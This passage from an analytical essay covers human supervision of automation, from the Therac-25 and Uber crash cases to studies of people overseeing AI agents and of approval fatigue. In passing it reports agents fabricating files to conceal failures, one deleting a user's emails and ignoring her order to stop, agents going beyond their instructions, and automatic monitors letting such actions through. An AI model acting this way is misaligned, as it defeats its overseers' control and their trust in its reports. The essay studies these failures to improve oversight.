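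The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but Leveson and Turner report that later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The operator sat outside the shielded treatment room and depended on a camera and an intercom, but that day the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She found out that something was wrong when the patient pounded on the door. He died of complications five months later.

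Pressing P was a reasonable decision on the evidence she had. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, explains that the operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes. AECL's documentation gave no sign that they could mean danger to a patient. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. A message that appears so often and rarely means harm has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The low dose reading made an overdose seem even less likely, but it was false, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. The program did not warn operators when this happened.

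An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her training had also given her the impression that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

Three weeks after the first accident in Tyler, the same operator made the same correction and got the same message. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She ran into the room instead of pressing P. The recent accident may have made her more cautious, but the sound was far better evidence than the message. By the time she heard it, the patient had already received a fatal dose.

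A better error message or a working camera might have prevented the second shot in the first accident. No information could have helped the operator interrupt an overdose that lasted less than a second. Preventing it required an interlock, and the earlier model shows that one would have worked. That model had the same software fault, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so at worst the fault blew fuses.

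The machine let operators press P up to five times before it required a full reset. In November 1985, four months before the first Tyler accident, Canadian radiation officials had asked AECL to remove the feature that let operators restart the machine with a single key after a malfunction.

### The alarm in the Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the Therac-25 operator, who could not see her patient, the car's safety driver had a view of the road through the windscreen. She also had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, but she was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events.

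| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and does not predict her path correctly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision, holds back the brakes and gives no alert | Still looking down |
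| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Starts to steer |

A tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement but gave no alert in the moments before the crash. The driver told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no interaction, and phone records showed she had been streaming a television show. She had spent about a third of the journey looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react.

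Uber deliberately delayed the alarm by one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard or the driver took over, but the system did so without alerting the driver that it was waiting for her. By the stopping rule, that was a mistake even if the worry was justified. A needless beep does far less harm than needless emergency braking, so the system should have required much less evidence to beep than to brake. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late to prevent the collision, though quick braking might have made it less severe.

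Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that people can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have enough control to take it. The alarm a fifth of a second before impact signalled that action was necessary, but the supervisor no longer had enough control to take it. They also warn against giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

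The driver was watching something else, so more detail on the tablet would not have helped, but an earlier sound might have. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic braking. These switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and its automatic braking would have started at 1.4 seconds. Without any action by the driver, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

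The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber's test cars had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note events. About five months before the crash, a new tablet made the notes easier to enter, and Uber removed the second person. The driver then had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice that she was watching television.

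When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and left Volvo's warning and braking switched on. It also installed a camera that alerted the people in the car when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Robotaxi monitors

Companies still rely on people to stop automated cars. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat, where they had no steering wheel or pedals, to monitor the car and intervene if necessary. The robot cell's operator is in a similar position.

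Little published evidence shows how well these monitors perform. Crash reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, cover collisions but not how often a monitor prevented one or stopped a car that was driving safely. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a monitor who rarely intervenes is supervising a car that drives very well or missing its mistakes.

There is slightly more information about teleoperators, who control a car remotely. According to *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), a German news report from July, Tesla told NHTSA for the first time that a teleoperator had caused a crash, by steering a car into a tree stump without major damage. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter post critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts five teleoperator interventions in later crash reports.

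These cases show that taking over can cause a crash as well as prevent one, but not how often it does either, because a successful intervention would usually go unreported. To judge the monitors, a regulator would need a record of every intervention, a recording of the seconds before it, and a sample of journeys in which the monitor did not intervene.

### Taking over from an automated ship

In a simulator, unlike in the robotaxi record, researchers know which situations require intervention. Researchers in Norway put seven navigators through eight traffic situations each, for a total of 56 runs. They chose difficult situations based on real crossings of a fjord.

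In each run, the automated ship alerted the navigator to a possible conflict and displayed its planned route on a chart. The navigator then had one to two minutes to judge the plan before the ship carried it out. In some runs the plan was poor or dangerous. Independent experts had decided beforehand when a navigator should take over, and the method excludes situations on which they disagree. This let the researchers count correct, missed and needless interventions.

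Performance depended heavily on the situation. In one, all seven navigators correctly took over. In another, five of the seven took over when they should have left the ship alone, and two of these interventions brought it dangerously close to other traffic. The navigators did not realise this and thought they had handled the situation well.

The navigators also had very different criteria for taking over. One took over in seven of the eight situations, including every one that required it and several that did not. Another took over only twice. All of them had the same chart, so the difference came from the navigators rather than the display.

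How well the navigators thought they understood the ship's reasoning was not clearly related to how often they were right. The researchers nevertheless want future systems to explain more. More explanation may help, but this experiment did not test that, since everyone saw the same minimal display. Some navigators who intervened needlessly said they wanted to make the manoeuvre as soon as possible. A button to approve the plan and start it immediately might have prevented these interventions, even without more explanation.

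Danger was also much more frequent in the simulator than on an ordinary voyage, because intervention was necessary in half of the runs. With the costs from the robot cell example, even odds of danger would lower the threshold from 20 to 0.002, and an operator should stop almost every time. A ship's navigator should not intervene that readily, since taking over creates risks of its own. Still, navigators who expect trouble in every other run should intervene on weaker evidence than they would during a quiet month at sea. The results can be used to compare displays or people under the same conditions, but not to predict how often a navigator would miss a rare failure in service.

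### Why operators hesitate to stop

The operator may not weigh the consequences of stopping the arm as the stopping rule assumes. A needless stop affects them immediately, while any single decision to let the arm run will almost certainly turn out well.

Suppose these pressures lead the operator to treat a missed stop as being as bad as 100 needless stops, instead of 500. The threshold for stopping then rises from 20 to about 100, so the two cues together, with a ratio of 64, no longer lead to a stop. The plant could pay for the second cue and train the operator to read it without changing the operator's behaviour.

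In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people tend to avoid using emergency stops in general because they can cause costly interruptions and slow, awkward restarts. Instead, people let the process run or find an unofficial way around the problem. Herrmann supports this with examples and earlier literature, not with measurements of how the difficulty of restarting affects stopping. The explanation is plausible and fits the late shutdown at Milford Haven, although the alarm flood there makes it hard to tell how much the disruption of stopping contributed.

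If Herrmann is right, a plant could get more correct stops without changing the display, by shortening the restart procedure or promising not to criticise anyone for a needless stop. Halving the penalty for a needless stop halves the threshold for stopping, which helps a hesitant operator as much as doubling the strength of the evidence. Needless stops would also become more frequent, so managers would have to keep their promise.

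### A pause button beside the emergency stop

Herrmann proposes a second control for temporary intervention. An emergency stop shuts the system down until someone restarts it, whereas an intervention button would interrupt it for a set time or until the user allowed it to resume. The automation would stay active in the background.

His example is the emergency braking assistant in a truck, which can brake unnecessarily when cars join the motorway close in front. Some drivers turn the assistant off at junctions and then forget to turn it on again. With an intervention button, the assistant would turn back on automatically after a preset time and signal that it had done so. If drivers pressed the button at every junction, the manufacturer could also see from the records that the assistant needed adjusting.

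A momentary pause could help the operator of the robot cell even more, because the operator could act before deciding whether to shut the cell down. Suppose a needless pause is a tenth as bad as a needless full stop. A missed stop is then as bad as 5,000 needless pauses, and the ratio needed to justify a pause drops to about 2, so a tilted casting, with a ratio of 8, is enough. The operator can pause at once, read the pressure while the arm is still, and then either stop the cell fully or let it continue.

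Over a million swings, with a pressure check that takes 0.8 seconds, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Total cost, in needless full stops |
|---|---|
| Check the pressure, then stop | About 54,000 |
| Never stop | 50,000 |
| Pause on a tilt, then check the pressure | About 38,000 |

The pause makes the same display useful because it gives the operator time to read it. But one safe swing in ten shows a tilt, so the pause would interrupt the arm about 240 times a shift, and a clearer first cue would still help. The pause also works only if the arm can stop gently enough not to throw the casting.

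Herrmann has not tested the proposal, and it carries risks. An operator with two buttons has to choose between them, which takes time and allows mistakes. The operator might press pause when a technician is inside the fence and the emergency stop is needed. A timed restart suits a braking assistant, but in the robot cell it could kill the technician. The arm should therefore stay still after a pause until the operator deliberately releases it.

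The Therac-25 shows the danger of making that release too easy. Its P key also let operators resume quickly after a pause, and they learned to press it without finding out why the machine had stopped. But the robot cell's operator would pause the arm because of something they had seen, and would know what to check before releasing it, whereas the Therac-25 had detected a fault that its operator could neither see nor interpret. A single key is reasonable for ending a pause that the operator began, but when the machine has stopped itself, the operator should have to look at the patient, or the casting, before it will start again.

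## Do these findings hold for people supervising AI agents?

Many programmers and office workers now supervise AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. These agents stop and wait for permission to proceed, as the Therac-25 did. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout. The agent reads the code, changes it and runs some tests, while a panel shows a running record of its steps. The programmer is the operator, and can approve or refuse a step when the agent asks, type a correction, or interrupt the agent.

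*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that some of them set limits beforehand, some follow the work as it happens, and others review the result at the end. How closely they supervise depends on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they have.

### How the job differs from the robot cell

| | Robot cell | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
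| Direct view | The arm and the casting, through the window | Usually none |
| Source of the display | Sensors | Often the agent's own account of its steps |
| Amount to follow | One swing every 12 seconds | Sometimes hundreds of steps, in several sessions at once |
| What prompts a decision | Nothing, unless an alarm sounds | A request for approval, if the settings require one |
| If the operator does nothing | The arm keeps moving | The agent waits if it has asked, and otherwise keeps working |
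| Undoing a mistake | Impossible once the casting flies off | Often possible, but not after sending an email |

For someone supervising an AI agent, the closest equivalent of a physical process is the actual state of the files, accounts and web pages the agent is changing. An operator can usually check this by opening the file or website, but the record of the agent's actions is already on the screen and quicker to read. That record can also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files.

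It makes a large difference whether the agent asks for approval before acting. If it does, the operator judges a proposal, much like the participants in the Australian drone experiments, and can usually take as long as they like. An operator whose agent acts without asking is in the same position as someone watching the robot arm.

Operators may also watch several agents at once. *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, quotes an engineer who usually opens three or four sessions and checks in when he needs to. In Senders's terms, if following one session properly took a third of his time, following four would take a third more time than he has.

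An agent's stop control can be weaker too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The red button in the robot cell halts the arm whatever its program is doing, but an agent has to interpret a typed order to stop, so its operator needs a command that halts the program itself.

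### Small errors in a long record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes using a record of its work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its display lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots alongside.

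In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online order went wrong, as did five of ten completed attempts to collect a website's tuna recipes. The third task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six of these attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. Participants found the record wordy, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after looking away.

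The failed pizza order resembles the valve light at Three Mile Island because the record showed what the agent had tried to do, and the participant mistook that for what it had done. The record listed three items as added, but the shopping cart contained two. Unlike the reactor crew, the participant could have checked by looking at the cart.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the explanation and 65 percent with the checklist. They also took longest with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

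Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps looked reasonable. The steps may have reassured them, just as a progress display may have reassured the reactor crews supervising a plant-wide agent. People can easily approve of a plan to visit the aquarium's website and look up the prices without finding out that one price was a guess.

In the third study, the researchers combined the full record with the checklist and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this view and four with the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

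| | Old view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made 48 judgements with each view, so the difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either view, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers. Fuller displays helped in the same way in the Australian experiments. Twelve people are too few to establish that pattern, but there is no evidence here that the new view reduced missed errors, and people who missed them were more confident.

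This may be partly because the checklist repeated the agent's account. The researchers wrote it by hand from the record, so if the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. The signallers on the Cambrian lines had the same problem with their green flags. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the views.

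### Code that passes its checks

The browser studies tested people on finished answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tracked how 36 people checked a coding agent while working with it. Each participant completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

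Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Participants were active during the tasks, and the researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
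| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. A display listing untested requirements might help at this stage. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it.

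People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who did not. Repairing code also takes time, so this difference does not show that the others would have found the defect with five more minutes of reading. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful checking, and people who succeeded spent a larger share of their time not typing. A manager who judged operators by how busy they looked could therefore rate the less successful ones higher.

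Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Frequent users of agents did no better than infrequent users.

The order of tasks also hints at automation complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success can undo the effect of a visible failure, an operator whose agent fails once a week will rarely be on guard. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

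Overall performance improved from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three tasks. This feedback may have helped them, as Robison found it did in the vigilance experiment. Practice or suspicion could also explain the improvement, since one participant concluded that there might be a trap.

### Approval fatigue

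Operators can approve each action before the agent takes it, instead of reviewing finished work. The drawback is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

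A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect operator approves 97 percent of all requests. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

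This is the closest thing to a vigilance decrement that anyone has measured in people supervising agents. It is also Anthropic's evidence for a change to its own product, which was to replace these requests with an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they probably took less care than programmers at work. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. We cannot tell whether testers had stopped reading or wanted more evidence before refusing, because we don't know how often they refused harmless commands.

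Even if the true rate is several times higher at work, it would be a poor safeguard. Many users also avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex, found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, these users had in effect approved almost any action.

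Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This may be because a plan describes the whole approach in terms that the user cares about, while a request may show one line of code. Plans may also be wrong more often, or users may prefer a different approach. Reviewing the plan cannot replace later checks, because the agent may depart from it or carry it out badly.

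### Would fewer requests help?

Advocates of sparse displays would expect operators to read requests more carefully if there were fewer of them. Yan tested this on 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model let through actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

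| | User decides every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so screening removed only harmless requests. People with screening still blocked no more of the unrequested actions than the group that saw every request. That counts against the simplest argument for showing people fewer requests, but a session of about 11 minutes was probably too short for much fatigue to build up.

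The rules did worst because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were not entirely comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people for only the rules group. Some approvals were also reasonable, since few people would mind an assistant calling the airport to confirm their flight. All three groups felt about equally in control, which is another reason not to judge a design by how its users feel.

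### Letting the agent run

Some developers argue that checking every step is neither possible nor necessary. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage an agent can do. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user for approval, but a separate AI agent reviewed them automatically, approving 713 and refusing seven. An operator who spent ten seconds on each request would have needed two hours to find those seven.

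How much of the operator's time a check is worth depends on the harm it might prevent. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful and the damage takes ten hours to repair. A check that always caught the harm would save six minutes per request on average, so it would be worth up to six minutes of the operator's time. If the damage takes ten minutes to repair, the check is worth at most six seconds. It makes sense to let the agent edit files that the operator can restore, but to stop it for a check before it deletes a customer database.

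Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals more often, but also interrupted it more often. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5 to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening, and argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

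The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. People who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, so interruptions would tend to rise when they stop approving each one, even if they watched no more closely. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the failures that users should have interrupted but did not, a figure that robotaxi companies also leave out.

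Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible, based on about a million actions that Claude itself classified. If that is roughly right, operators of agents can repair most mistakes afterwards, unlike the operator of the robot cell. But they still have to find the mistakes, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects while reviewing finished code with no deadline for each task.

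Automatic reviewers do the job of a trip and have similar limits. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company advised against using it in place of careful human review on systems where mistakes could have very serious consequences. Its engineers had also removed the agent's explanations from the reviewer's input so that they could not bias it towards approval. The reviewer performed worse when they put back the explanations and the results of the agent's actions. Future studies could test whether people also judge an action better without the agent's reasons for it.

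### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is more than fatigue from repeated approvals, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a reactor operator's job is to look after the reactor, but the user of an agent wants a finished piece of work and has to supervise along the way. The user can't read all the requests and the whole record, so they approve without much thought. Users also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge expected of process operators.

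AI agents add a problem that Bainbridge could not have foreseen, because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI models. If tired operators approve whatever reads fluently, later models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve and hard to check, which would weaken supervision further.

The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on. Approval fatigue has good support. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on programmers' own accounts. Nobody has followed a group of operators for a year to see whether they catch fewer errors at the end. *Looks Fine to Me* shows that skilled programmers catch more errors, so a loss of skill would be worrying, but it doesn't show that such a loss happens. The training loop is a reasonable hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe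 it as a potential one.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work continues. The programmers who frequently used agents still caught no more defects, which is also weak evidence against this objection. Another objection is that better displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor people's judgement, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session.

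Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would be familiar in a control room: breaks, rotation, and regular practice without the automation. They would also insert known errors into an agent's work to see whether the operator catches them, much as a plant could show test images of a tilted casting. Other remedies suit office work better. Operators could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or review related changes together instead of approving them one by one. Employers could also assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. These proposals are sensible, but hardly any have been tested in trials with agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how well operators pay attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

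### Monitoring, intervention and the law

Gaube and colleagues offer a way to sort these failures. They divide human oversight into monitoring and intervention and list five preconditions for doing both successfully. Each precondition has a counterpart in the studies of agents.

| Precondition | Example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The right information is available | The record listed three items, but the cart held two |
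| The operator detects it | Testers approved a dangerous command placed in front of them |
| The operator interprets it correctly | Five test results revealed a defect that the programmer did not recognise |
| The operator is able to act | Programmers recognised four defects but did not manage to fix them |
| An effective intervention exists | The agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop |

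More information on the screen addresses the first precondition, and may help with the third. It does little for someone who has stopped reading.

The framework also divides supervision among several people. Someone may watch the system in real time, while developers look for patterns across thousands of tasks and compliance officers enforce the rules. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time supervision may be infeasible when many agents work together. The developers would then matter most, although they can only prevent future failures.

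Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these preconditions a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

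The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 would cover someone supervising an agent that screens job applicants, but not most of the people in these studies, because an ordinary coding assistant usually falls outside the high-risk category.

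Requiring a stop button is useful, as the deleted emails show, but the button helps only an operator who notices that something is wrong. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. The programmers knew that the checks were incomplete, and the drivers on Victor's test track knew that their car had limits, yet many in both groups failed to act on that knowledge. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many failures an operator must catch. To find out whether supervision is effective, a regulator could ask the provider for a trial with planted failures.

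### Which findings carry over

The research on judging proposals applies best to supervising AI agents, because an agent's request for approval is a proposal. Designers should expect explanations to make people faster and more willing to accept good work, but should not rely on explanations to expose bad work. The lesson of the Three Mile Island light also applies almost unchanged. A display of what an agent has done should get its information directly from the files or website, not through the agent.

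Findings that depend on fractions of a second mostly do not apply to people supervising AI agents. When an agent is waiting for approval, it does no harm for the operator to open another window, so the half-second glance that makes a stop too late in the robot cell hardly matters. Pausing an agent also usually causes little disruption, so operators can do it on much weaker evidence than they would need to halt a production line. Speed still matters in some cases, such as when the operator notices a mistake while the agent is trading shares or deleting files.

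Nobody has properly tested the vigilance decrement in people who watch a running agent without being asked to approve anything. In early 2026, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, far shorter than Mackworth's two-hour watch, but one in a thousand lasted over 40 minutes. As agents improve, runs will probably get longer and failures rarer, and both changes tend to make failures harder to catch. It is also unknown whether a busy log of steps draws attention away from the files themselves, as the speedometer drew the driver's attention from the light at Llanbadarn.

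Ecological displays are also untried for supervising AI agents. Some relations should hold in software, much as conservation of mass does in a physical plant. For instance, payments should match orders, and an agent asked to change the checkout page should not alter staff records. A display could compare the scope of the request with what the agent changed, and alert the supervisor only when the two differ.

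These ideas would be easier to test on agents than on reactors or trains. Researchers can record one run of an agent, plant a failure in it, and replay it to hundreds of people using different displays. They could then count how often people failed to stop the agent when they should have and how often they stopped it needlessly, which almost none of the transparency experiments did.
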